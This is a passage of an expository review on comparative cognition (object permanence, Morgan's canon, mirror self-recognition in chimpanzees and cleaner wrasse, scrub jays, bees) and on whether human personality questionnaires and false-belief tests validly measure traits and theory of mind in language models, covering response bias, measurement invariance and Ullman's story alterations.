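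The movable container added an auxiliary task demand, which is something a task requires that is not part of the capacity being tested. Here, the dogs had to ignore an interesting object that a human hand was moving around. This demand explains their failure, but a dog that is easily distracted might also lack object permanence. The positive evidence comes from later studies with several independent measures, which Voudouris and colleagues take to suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

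### Morgan's canon and the charge of bias

C. Lloyd Morgan, one of the founders of comparative psychology, had a dog that could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen the dog first lift the latch by accident, which opened the gate, and then gradually learn to repeat it. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that the dog understood latches. In 1894 Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that psychologists should not attribute an action to a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one can explain it.

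Morgan's canon makes researchers less likely to credit an animal with a capacity it lacks. Sober objects that it does nothing to prevent the opposite error, denying an animal a capacity it has. A rule that always favoured the richer explanation would make that second error less likely, but nobody would think this enough to justify the rule.

Many researchers have defended Morgan's canon on grounds of simplicity, but Morgan did not. He thought the simplest hypothesis about animals is that they are just like us, and that this was a reason to distrust simplicity. Cladistic parsimony, which favours explanations with fewer evolutionary changes, can also count against the canon. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that fewer evolutionary changes may mean more cognitive processes, so the close relationship between humans and chimpanzees could favour attributing to chimpanzees both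 human-like causal learning and simpler kinds.

A better defence starts from associative learning, in which an animal comes to connect two events, such as a bell and food, or an action and its result. Nearly all vertebrates can learn this way, as can honeybees and cuttlefish, so it is a serious rival explanation for almost any trained behaviour. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich replies that this argument may be partly circular. If researchers choose the associative explanation whenever two explanations fit, associative learning will look more widespread than the evidence shows. Researchers can also invent an associative explanation for almost any result after the fact. Heyes warns against both ignoring associative learning and assuming that it is always better than a more cognitive explanation.

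The canon is much easier to defend as advice on which control conditions to run. If an experiment's results fit both the higher and the lower explanation, the reasonable response is to leave the question open and design a better experiment. Practice seems to be moving this way. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a commentary on a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists, concludes that they still value the canon but apply it less dogmatically than in the past.

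### Standards that people don't meet either

A researcher can also be unfair to animals by setting the standard too high. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner uses the term anthropofabulation for the mistake of defining a capacity by human performance while also exaggerating what people normally do.

Both sides of the debate over theory of mind in chimpanzees agree that chimpanzees respond to what others can see when they compete for food but mostly fail to do so when they cooperate. Some researchers count success in competition as a limited theory of mind. Sceptics such as Penn and Povinelli require an animal to reason about mental states across very different situations. But Povinelli has conceded that people don't rely on this ability in most everyday dealings with others, since they can usually respond to posture, gaze and habit. A test of "genuine" theory of mind may therefore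 compare what chimpanzees usually do with what people do at their best.

Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who argued that an explanation of a mental operation common to people and animals should apply to both. This means using the same criteria for both and giving both a fair chance to meet them. Buckner cites a review by Christophe Boesch, who found that nearly every such comparison compared captive chimpanzees with free-living humans, or gave the humans familiar materials, a parent nearby and an experimenter of their own species.

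I don't think this settles whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, since much of the dispute is over what the term should mean.

Lowering the standard makes the claim easier to support but also weaker. Responding to a rival's line of sight falls well short of understanding that Sally has a false belief.

### A chimpanzee, a fish and a robot at the mirror

In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees a mirror for ten days, then anaesthetised them and put red dye on an eyebrow and an ear, where they could not see it directly. When the mirror was returned, they touched the marks far more often than they had without it. Gallup took this as evidence that they recognised themselves, and many researchers have treated the mirror test as a test of self-awareness. Macaques in the same study did not pass. According to Asterisk, elephants also failed at first, but only because the mirrors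 were too small.

In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that a small fish, the cleaner wrasse, could pass the mirror test. They injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat, and three of four fish scraped their throats after seeing the mark in a mirror. The fish did not react to a transparent mark, or to a coloured one without a mirror. Kohda and colleagues left open whether the fish were self-aware or the test measured something else. De Waal replied that self-awareness probably comes in degrees. Gallup objected that the mark looked like the parasites that cleaner wrasse pick off other fish, so the wrasse might be especially likely to react to it.

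A larger study by Kohda's group in 2022 tested some of these alternatives. All 14 new fish scraped when they had a brown mark and a mirror, but none did when the mark was blue or green. They also didn't scrape when they saw another fish with a brown mark, which counts against a simple reflex triggered by seeing a parasite. The colour result is harder to interpret, because a fish that recognises itself may have no reason to remove a mark that doesn't look like a parasite. But it also shows that the behaviour is much narrower than a chimpanzee's curiosity about a red mark on its eyebrow.

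Sober's analysis helps to explain why a chimpanzee's pass is stronger evidence than a fish's. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, so a single change could account for self-recognition in both. Fish are distant relatives, and since macaques usually fail, the behaviour probably evolved separately in fish and apes. Parsimony then gives no reason either to attribute the human mechanism to fish or to deny it, so the case that fish have it must rest on the experimental controls.

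An engineer could program a robot to find a red patch in its camera image, calculate where the patch is on its own body and touch it. The robot would pass the mirror test every time, but this would be no evidence of self-awareness beyond what the program already shows. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner and two colleagues did something similar with pigeons in 1981, training them in separate steps until the birds used a mirror to find and peck at spots on their own bodies.

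### Crows, octopuses and bees

Animals distantly related to humans are a hard case for the strong thesis, which holds that a capacity claim needs known similarity to humans. Many researchers attribute quite sophisticated capacities to birds, bees and octopuses, despite their having brains unlike ours. Birds have no neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that handles much of mammals' complex processing, although other regions of their brains do similar work. A bee's brain is about the size of a grass seed, and an octopus has clusters of neurons in its arms.

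Some of the best evidence comes from western scrub jays, members of the crow family that hide food and return for it later. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays hide worms, which they prefer but which rot, and peanuts, which keep. After four hours the jays searched mainly for worms, but after about five days, those that had learned that worms go bad searched for peanuts. Clayton and Dickinson removed the food before these tests, so the birds could not have been following the smell. The jays seem to remember what they hid, where and how long ago. Researchers call this "episodic-like" memory to avoid claiming that the birds relive the event as people do.

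Cuttlefish also appear to keep track of what they ate, where and when. Their lineage split from that of vertebrates more than 550 million years ago, so if they share this capacity with jays, it may have evolved independently. Both animals live with changing food supplies, which would explain why each needs such a memory. But similar needs don't guarantee similar mechanisms, since bats, birds and insects all fly with wings built from different structures. The philosopher Paul Griffiths also argues that the independent evolution of similar traits (convergence) is harder to establish than their inheritance from a common ancestor (homology), because researchers seldom know enough about the problems and constraints an animal's ancestors faced.

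In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues used transfer to a new task as a control in a study of honeybees. They trained the bees to choose the maze arm marked with the same colour as a sample at the entrance. A bee that had only learned to fly towards blue would not have known which arm to choose when patterns replaced the colours, but the bees kept choosing the match. They also transferred the rule from smells to colours. This is good evidence that bees can respond to sameness itself, though not that they think about it as people do.

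The remaining similarity is limited but useful. These animals have nervous systems made of neurons, they learn by association, and they have to find food and avoid danger. Researchers therefore know many of the ways these animals might pass a test without having the capacity being tested, and can design controls to rule those out. Animals distantly related to humans are strong evidence against requiring much "known similarity" if the term means likeness to humans. The requirement is more plausible if the term also includes knowledge of an animal's likely shortcuts, but "similarity" is then a misleading name for it.

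The earlier worked example shows how much controls can add. Passing three independent tasks, each with a false-pass rate of 60%, raises the probability that the subject has the capacity to 0.77. Passing a single task with controls that cut the false-pass rate to 20% raises it to 0.82. Passing three such tasks raises it to 0.99, provided that a different shortcut works on each.

Results from several tasks can also count against an explanation that has to be changed to fit each one. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call argue that theory of mind explains a whole range of chimpanzee experiments, while the main alternative needs a new behavioural rule for each experiment. Alex Taylor and colleagues recommend studying an animal's errors, limits and biases as well as its successes, because too many different processes could produce a success.

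However, published successes may give too favourable a picture. In a survey of 210 comparative cognition researchers, the median respondent expected to publish 80% of their studies, and some said they left studies unpublished because the results were negative or uninteresting. Researchers also tend to attribute a failed replication to some change in the setting. But they have at least been able to assume that animals have not learned about the test from written descriptions.

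## Do human questionnaires measure the same traits in language models?

People answer a personality questionnaire, which has no right answers, by rating themselves on statements such as "I worry about things", usually from 1 to 5. A single rating could reflect a trait, a mood or a careless click, so psychologists look for patterns in the answers of many people. They know these patterns well in humans, so researchers can check whether language models' answers follow them too.

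### How psychologists calibrate a questionnaire

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual steps in developing a questionnaire. Psychologists begin with a model of the construct they want to measure. The Big Five, a standard model of personality, describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions). Psychologists then write items for a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and give them to a sample of that population.

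Next they fit a statistical model to the answers, usually with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that would explain why some answers rise and fall together. They rewrite or drop items that do not follow the expected pattern and start again. They also hold back some of the data to check that the chosen items work for people whose answers were not used to choose them. They score individuals and use the scores to predict behaviour only after these steps, and the evidence covers only the population they sampled.

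The simplest measurement model has one equation per item:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ × ξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a person's answer to item i, and ξ is that person's level of the trait. The intercept αᵢ is the expected answer at a trait level of zero. The loading λᵢ is the change in the answer for each extra unit of the trait, and the noise εᵢ covers everything else that affects the answer. If answers and trait levels are both standardised to a variance of 1, the loading is the correlation between them, and its square is the share of the variance in the answers that the trait explains.

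### Measurement invariance

The equation holds for the people whose answers went into it. Psychologists can carry it over to a new group only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance, which the psychometrician William Meredith defined formally in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of answers and g is group membership. In words, once we know someone's level of the trait, also knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answers.

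Suppose two groups of people are equally extraverted, but the second lives in a place where most people disapprove of parties. The second group rates "I like to go to parties" a point lower, so the item has a lower intercept for that group, and a naive comparison makes the group look less extraverted. In a third group, only rich people can afford parties. The group's answers mostly reflect income, so the item has a lower loading on extraversion and measures it poorly even within that group.

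Psychologists distinguish weaker and stronger forms of invariance. Metric invariance requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. Comparing average scores requires scalar invariance. To test for either form, researchers fit the model to both groups with the relevant parameters forced to be equal, then check whether it fits noticeably worse than when those parameters can differ.

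Sühr and colleagues describe two ways a human questionnaire can fail with a language model. In a population mismatch, the trait may apply to the model, but the loadings and intercepts come from a population the model does not belong to. In a construct mismatch, the trait itself may not apply. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of a model that endorses "I worry about the future". In people, anxiety presupposes a lasting self, an experience of time and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current language models have these. Recalibrating the items might fix a population mismatch, but it would not help if the model has no anxiety to measure.

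### One item in people and in GPT-4

The BFI-2, a widely used Big Five questionnaire, has an item that asks people whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. The item is supposed to measure openness, which the BFI-2 calls open-mindedness. By convention, an item counts as measuring a trait if its loading on that trait is at least .30 in size. In a sample of 470 people, this item loaded .60 on open-mindedness and between −.03 and .22 on the other four traits.

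Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times and estimated the loadings from its answers. The item's loading on open-mindedness was .25, and no other loading reached .30. Open-mindedness therefore explains about 6% of the variance in GPT-4's answers to the item (.25²), compared with about 36% in people's answers (.60²).

The example is more useful for showing how the method works than for describing language models. The GPT-4 version tested dates from June 2023, and it gave the same answer in all 100 runs to 18 of the 60 items. Sühr and colleagues had to leave these items out because an item whose answers never vary has no correlations. The label "open-mindedness" is also loose for GPT-4. The analysis produces five unnamed components, and the researchers named each one after the trait whose items loaded on it most strongly. These names mean little if the items do not form five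 clear groups.

The hardest limitation to judge is the use of 100 runs of one model in place of 100 people. If one person filled in the same questionnaire 100 times, the answers would vary mostly with mood and attention and might not show the five dimensions along which people differ. GPT-4's low loading may therefore result from treating runs as people.

### Is a model an individual or a population?

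Psychologists use questionnaires to learn about individuals, but they validate them on groups. It is unclear what the group should be for language models, and researchers have tried three options.

Some researchers treat repeated runs of one model as a sample of participants. Lin warns that counting 1,000 replies from one model as 1,000 independent participants makes the results look far more precise than they are.

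Others create variation by having the model answer as different personas, each given as a short description. Sühr and colleagues (2023) gave the BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 under each of 100 personas, one of them a vegan who works in marketing and practises yoga daily. None of the models reproduced the human pattern, in which the items form five groups, though GPT-4 showed some separation between items and their opposites.

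The researchers could not run the standard test of invariance, because it requires the human measurement model to fit each group's answers reasonably well on its own, and it fitted none of the language models' answers. A model with one factor per trait also fitted people's answers poorly, scoring .79 on a common index of fit where .95 is acceptable, compared with .78 for GPT-4. When the researchers split each trait into three narrower ones, as the questionnaire's designers intended, the fit rose to .90 for people and fell to .55 for GPT-4. Adding a factor for the general tendency to agree brings the fit for human data to about the acceptable level, but with the language models' answers the calculation failed to produce a solution.

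The third option is to treat each model as one individual and test many models. This is closest to how people talk about models, but it raises a sampling problem. Sühr and colleagues counted about 4,500 models on a single public leaderboard, many of them variants of a few originals. Many models in such a sample may therefore be too closely related to count as independent individuals.

Whether to compare personas or models depends on the research question, not on the mathematics. Personas can show how well a model plays characters, whereas comparing many models in their default state can show whether a questionnaire detects stable differences between them.

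### Agreeing with opposites

Many questionnaires contain both forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Researchers recode the reverse-keyed answers before averaging, so a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes a 2.

Mixing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items helps to detect response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. In 2023 Sühr and colleagues measured this bias by subtracting the average recoded score on reverse-keyed items from the average score on forward-keyed ones. The gap averaged about zero in a sample of just over a million people who took a personality test online. It was 1.5 points for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which is very rare in people.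 GPT-4's gap of 0.6 was within the normal range, though larger than that of 89% of people.

Three models are too few to show how models differ in general. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff tested 56 in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026). Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. The researchers treated each model as one respondent and used 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures a single trait. Five came from a 300-item Big Five inventory, which 20,993 people had answered. The other 24 were questionnaires and tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, that measured attitudes to risk, and 1,507 people had taken them.

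Their main test follows from a simple model of how a respondent answers. Let θ be the respondent's trait level and b the bias, which is positive for someone who leans towards the high end of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint is 3, the average answers are roughly:

Forward-keyed items: F = θ + b

Reverse-keyed items: R = 6 − θ + b

A higher trait level raises the average on forward-keyed items and lowers the average on reverse-keyed items, while the bias shifts both averages in the same direction. For example, two unbiased people with trait levels of 4 and 2 would average 4 and 2 on the forward-keyed items, but 2 and 4 on the reverse-keyed items. Two respondents with the same trait level of 3 but biases of +1 and −1 would average 4 and 2 on both kinds of item.

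The general result comes from working out how F and R vary together across respondents:

Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, 6 − θ + b) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

The constant 6 drops out, and the two terms that mix θ and b cancel. So the correlation between the two averages is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. The results of Meyer and colleagues hardly needed a statistical test:

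| Trait | Correlation in people | Correlation in models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 |

If the trait and the bias are independent and the noise is small, the share of the variance due to bias can be calculated from these correlations as (1 + correlation) / 2. For neuroticism, bias accounts for 9% of the variance between people and 84% of the variance between models. Across the five traits, the range is 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. These percentages restate the correlations, so they add no new evidence.

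Meyer and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations stayed between +.55 and +.74 without those models. Language models sometimes mishandle negation, which is common in reverse-keyed items, but leaving out the items with negation made almost no difference.

Another possible explanation is that developers train all their models towards a similar character. The models would then differ little in the trait, and bias would account for most of the remaining differences even if every model had a strong personality. But one would then expect most models to score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, whereas the estimated trait scores cluster near the midpoint of the scale. A respondent who ignores the content of the items also scores at the midpoint, because the answers to forward-keyed items and the recoded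 answers to reverse-keyed items cancel out. The clustering therefore fits response bias better, at least for the panel as a whole.

The cause of the bias is unclear. Training on human ratings can make a model too ready to agree, but that alone would not explain why some models in the panel leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. Each model's bias was fairly stable within the same type of instrument, so it was not random noise.

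### Does the bias disappear in more capable models?

Among the open models, the size of the bias fell only slightly as the number of parameters grew (correlations between −.14 and −.25, none statistically significant). The proprietary models, which were the most capable in the panel, were less biased. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice the median on openness and extraversion, and was between one and two times the median on neuroticism. Their forward-reverse correlations were positive but weaker than those of the open models, though ten models are too few for a firm estimate.

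Meyer and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models remain outside the human range. This seems too strong for the two traits on which proprietary models matched the median person. The conclusion rests partly on a comparison with the average human profile. Across the instruments with both kinds of item, that profile had a bias of 0.09, while proprietary models averaged 0.23 and open ones 0.48. They prefer this comparison because averaging removes the noise in people's answers. But averaging also lets one person's tendency to agree cancel another's tendency to disagree, so the average profile looks less biased than most people are.

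The bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality inventory. One suggested reason is that training data contain more about personality tests, including how people answer them. The proprietary models took the risk tests without first writing out intermediate steps, so these results may not hold for models that do.

### When consistent answers mislead

Researchers often defend a questionnaire score by showing that the items agree with each other. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items k and the average correlation r̄ between them after recoding:

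alpha = k × r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

Alpha values above about .70 usually count as acceptable, but response bias also makes answers to different items correlate. Suppose respondents differ only in bias, and their raw answers to any two of ten items correlate at .60. If all ten items are forward-keyed, r̄ is .60 and alpha is .94, which looks excellent. If five are reverse-keyed, recoding turns 25 of the 45 correlations negative, so r̄ falls to −.07 and alpha falls below zero.

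Meyer and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had an average correlation of .61 and alphas between .85 and .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and one task had an alpha of −.52. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the models' apparent consistency was −.95, compared with −.41 for people. The models' correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95 when the researchers changed how they presented the items and read off the answers.

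A researcher can therefore give a model almost any profile by choosing the items. Suppose a model has an extraversion of 3 and a bias that adds 1 to every answer. It scores 4 on forward-keyed items, which makes it look outgoing. It also answers 4 on reverse-keyed items, but recoding turns that into a 2, which makes it look shy.

A balanced questionnaire removes this distortion from the score, but it can make a model that gives every item the same answer look like a fairly typical person. A model that answers 4 to everything scores exactly 3 on a balanced scale, which falls within the range of human averages that Sühr and colleagues cite for the Big Five (2.89 to 3.66).

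### Do the scores predict behaviour?

The final step of calibration is to check that scores predict behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) did this for 17 models, using established scales of sexism, racism and moral values. They paired each scale with a more realistic task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women with the same ages and occupations. For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black people moving to a new city. For morality, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

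When the researchers reworded the items, most models answered about as consistently as people. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon also made little difference to most of them. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86% on that scale but only 62% on the moral one.

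The scales correlated with each other roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (r = .47), and models that put more weight on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (r = −.37). Jung and colleagues take this as evidence of validity, but with only 17 models, neither correlation is statistically significant. A shared response bias could also produce a positive correlation between scales whose items are worded in the same direction, though it would not easily explain the negative one.

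The questionnaire scores did not predict behaviour in the realistic tasks. The correlations were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism scale but to recommend worse-off neighbourhoods to Black users more often. This may be because a blunt statement about women or Black people triggers a cautious reply that developers have trained into the model, while a request for a reference letter does not.

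The racism result is more convincing than the sexism one. Jung and colleagues scored the reference letters by counting words that earlier research had linked to gender stereotypes, and the list of "communal" words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Letters about women therefore get higher counts partly because "her" is also a possessive. They also used only one task for each scale, so a different task might have agreed better with the scores. Even so, a low score on these scales is poor evidence that a model will treat people fairly.

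### The case for measuring personality in models

Greg Serapio-García and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in a study first released in 2023 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They reported reliable and valid personality measurements in some language models, eight of 18 according to Jung and colleagues. Serapio-García and colleagues also found that the personality a prompt induced showed up in the text the model then wrote. The sexism and racism scales lacked this kind of evidence.

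The 2026 result does not refute this, because Serapio-García and colleagues measured variation between personas, while Meyer and colleagues measured variation between models in their default state. A model that answers as a shy person should agree with items about shyness and disagree with their opposites, so variation between personas can follow the trait closely. Both studies used the same 300-item inventory, in which 40–60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. Response bias lowers the apparent consistency of a balanced scale, so it probably doesn't explain the high reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues found.

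But reliable scores across personas show only that a model can play characters consistently. Similarly, an actor who filled in the questionnaire in 100 different roles might reproduce the Big Five very well, which would show that the actor understands how people differ but almost nothing about the actor's own personality. Testing whether the questionnaire measures a trait of the model itself requires looking at the model's default answers, and the 2026 evidence on those is mostly negative.

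Serapio-García's group may also have got a favourable result because Google's PaLM models, which they tested, were better at simulating a range of personalities, or because the longer inventory works better. Sühr and colleagues used personas too in their 2023 study, and found alphas of about .90 for GPT-4, slightly higher than for people. But the human measurement model fitted GPT-4's answers badly, so the high alphas did not show that the items measured the intended traits.

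### What a failure of invariance shows

If a questionnaire is not invariant between people and models, their scores are not comparable. A model that scores 4 on extraversion is not necessarily as extraverted as a person who scores 4, and research on how extraverted people behave can't be used to predict what the model will do. This is true whether the items work badly for models or the trait means something different for them.

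The failure does not show that the trait is absent. A badly translated questionnaire would fail the same test in a new country, even though the people there have personalities. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding too quickly that models lack dispositions, since stable ones might appear on instruments designed for models. Partly for this reason, Sühr and colleagues propose that researchers stop using human tests on AI systems and develop new ones.

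Matching loadings would show that two groups' answers have the same statistical structure, but not that the trait is present, because that structure could have more than one cause. Lin cites a stricter definition of validity, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the test-taker and differences in it cause differences in the score. Questionnaire items appear word for word in internet text, and Lin notes that models' answers can look coherent on familiar inventories and lose that coherence when the wording changes.

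### Does the problem extend to ability tests?

Meyer and colleagues studied only personality and attitudes to risk, and leave open whether their results extend further. Their figures for response bias are unlikely to apply directly to ability tests, because those have right answers. If the right answers on a four-option test are evenly spread, a model that always picks option A scores about 25%, so bias alone cannot produce a high score. Bias could produce a high score if the right answer were usually in the same place, so a false-belief test should vary whether the correct location comes first or second.

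Small changes to a prompt's format can still affect how models answer questions with correct answers, as well as questions of taste. Lin cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which such changes shifted accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points, though that is an extreme case and many models have improved since.

Ability tests must also be invariant, meaning that people and models with the same level of the ability should have the same chance of answering each item correctly. Sühr and colleagues argue that this can't be taken for granted even between two language models. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose one model gets 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right, while another gets 60% and 95%. Over all these questions, the first model scores 84% and the second 65%, but if the two subjects count equally,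 the first scores 70% and the second 78%. Extra training on law would raise the first model's total further, but it would be odd to call this a gain in general intelligence.

A researcher using a false-belief test could first check whether the same stories are hard for people and for models. If models match people's total score but fail stories that nearly every adult passes, and pass stories that many adults fail, the same score reflects different strengths in models and people.

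## Can training on human text produce a pass without the capacity?

A language model can pass a false-belief test in ways that a macaque or a young child can't, because its training data probably contain many of the tests and similar stories, along with discussions of the right answers. In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of training. Researchers have argued since then over how much of the models' success comes from having seen such text.

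In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. The model then completes a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. The right answer is "chocolate", because Sam has only the label to go on. In an altered version, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent and kept almost everything else the same. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the right answer is "popcorn".

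### Four ways to get the answer from text

Contamination is the simplest way a model could pass without the capacity, since textbooks and articles have repeated the Sally story for decades. Researchers can control for this by writing new stories and keeping them offline until after the test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Kosinski wrote forty new tasks to guard against memorisation.

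Testing a model on new stories doesn't rule out interpolation, which means answering a new item by combining the answers to similar ones. Even if the training text doesn't include the story about Sam's popcorn, it includes many stories about characters who trust a wrong label or look for something where they left it. If the character is mistaken in nearly all of these stories, "the character is mistaken" is a good guess for the next one. The transparent bag story controls for interpolation because it closely resembles the familiar stories but has a different answer.

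Cues in the wording can also reveal the answer. Sam reads the label just before the question, so a model could succeed by repeating whatever the label says. Swapping the two foods would show whether the model prefers one of the words, but a model that repeats the label would still pass. A story in which the label is irrelevant, for example because Sam can't read, would make it fail.

Researchers can also measure how well the wording alone predicts the answer. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a study in which Trott and colleagues did this with GPT-3's probabilities for the possible answers to a false-belief task. Experience of language might be enough for the task if those probabilities accounted for people's answers, but not if what the character knows still affected people's answers after controlling for the probabilities.

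The fourth route is training on human ratings of replies. People may prefer replies that sound as if the writer understands Sam, so a model could learn to write good explanations of her beliefs without using them to reach its answer. One control is to compare the model's answers before and after this training. Another is to test the model on a task where sounding right doesn't help, such as a game in which it has to predict an opponent's moves.

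### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's alterations

The early results are dated, since they concern models from 2022 and 2023. Kosinski first reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-old children. In the version he published in 2024, a model had to answer all eight scenarios in a task correctly to solve it, including some in which the character's belief is true. Of the 11 models he tested, GPT-4 did best, solving 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). Kosinski argued that either language models have theory of mind or the standard tests do not measure it.

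Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied to the first version. He used the same model and method as Kosinski, comparing the probabilities of the possible completions:

| Change to Sam's story | What Sam should believe | GPT-3.5's probability for "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
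| Sam can't read | Nothing in particular | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her about the popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

Ullman also altered a story similar to the Sally story, in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would look in the basket. But when Ullman had both men return and asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%, even though Mark had moved the cat himself. A model that had only learned that characters in such stories look in the wrong place would make this mistake, whereas one that kept track of what each man had seen should do at least as well on Mark's belief as on John's.

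Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply.

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's objection that Ullman altered only two of the forty tasks. Ullman also reported no human scores for the altered stories, though most adults would presumably find them easy. Removing an extra space from Ullman's prompt reversed one result he had reported. GPT-3.5 then favoured popcorn for the transparent bag, by 58% to 36%, when completing a sentence about which food Sam loves eating.

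Shapira and colleagues systematically altered Kosinski's stories, and their results greatly weakened the complaint about two tasks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered only 18.8% of the transparent-container stories correctly.

Ullman also rejects the dilemma, because a test can work for children without working for machines. He notes that children receive far less input than a language model and are probably built differently.

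### What GPT-4 was missing

With two possible answers, a model that guessed would be right about half the time. A score near 20% means that something was pulling the models towards the label. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out what by changing a few words at a time. They gave GPT-4 each version of 14 transparent-container stories 20 times:

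| What the story says | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| The character reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |
| She instead recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She instead visualises what is inside | 56% |

The last two rows are controls, which show that an extra sentence or a mention of the character's mind explains only part of the improvement. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed because it did not infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents. By July 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models* also cited work from 2025 in which spelling out such implications corrected many of the errors.

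GPT-4 responded sensibly to small differences in meaning, which counts against the idea that it was only matching whole stories. But the Sally story is supposed to test the inference from what someone sees to what she knows, which is arguably a central part of theory of mind. Telling GPT-4 that the character recognises the contents supplies the mental state it was supposed to infer.

The leading models of 2026 appear to have no comparable published scores on these stories, so it is unclear how often they still make this mistake. Ullman's alterations have been online since 2023 and may be in the training data, so even a perfect score would be hard to interpret, and a fair test would need new alterations.

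### Comparisons with people

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT models and Meta's LLaMA2 with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. According to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, both people and models scored close to the maximum on the false-belief tests, so those tests could hardly have revealed a difference.

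In a faux pas, someone says something hurtful without realising it. On a test using stories about these, GPT-4 did badly and LLaMA2 did better than people. But the speaker in a faux pas is always ignorant of something, so a model that attributes ignorance to everyone will correctly answer whether the speaker knew. When Strachan and colleagues varied how likely the speaker was to know, they found that LLaMA2's advantage was illusory and probably came from such a bias. GPT-4 could infer that the speaker didn't know, but it scored low because its answers were too cautious to commit to a conclusion.

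The same control corrected one score downwards and another upwards. The models tested in *Testing theory of mind* are also out of date, but the paper's method would work just as well on current ones.

*ToMBench* (2024), a larger set of tests, shows why false-belief stories are a narrow basis for claiming that a model has theory of mind. One version of GPT-4 outscored people on these stories, but across all the abilities tested, GPT-4 averaged 75.3% and people averaged 86.1%. One would expect this kind of gap if a model had mainly learned the stories' standard plot.

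### Two games against an opponent

Games avoid some of these problems, because the right move depends on earlier rounds and no text can contain it in advance. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (August 2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues used two games to test mentalization, which means inferring what others believe and intend in order to decide what to do. They compared 251 people with 2,099 "agents", which were repeated runs of four models from 2025 or earlier.

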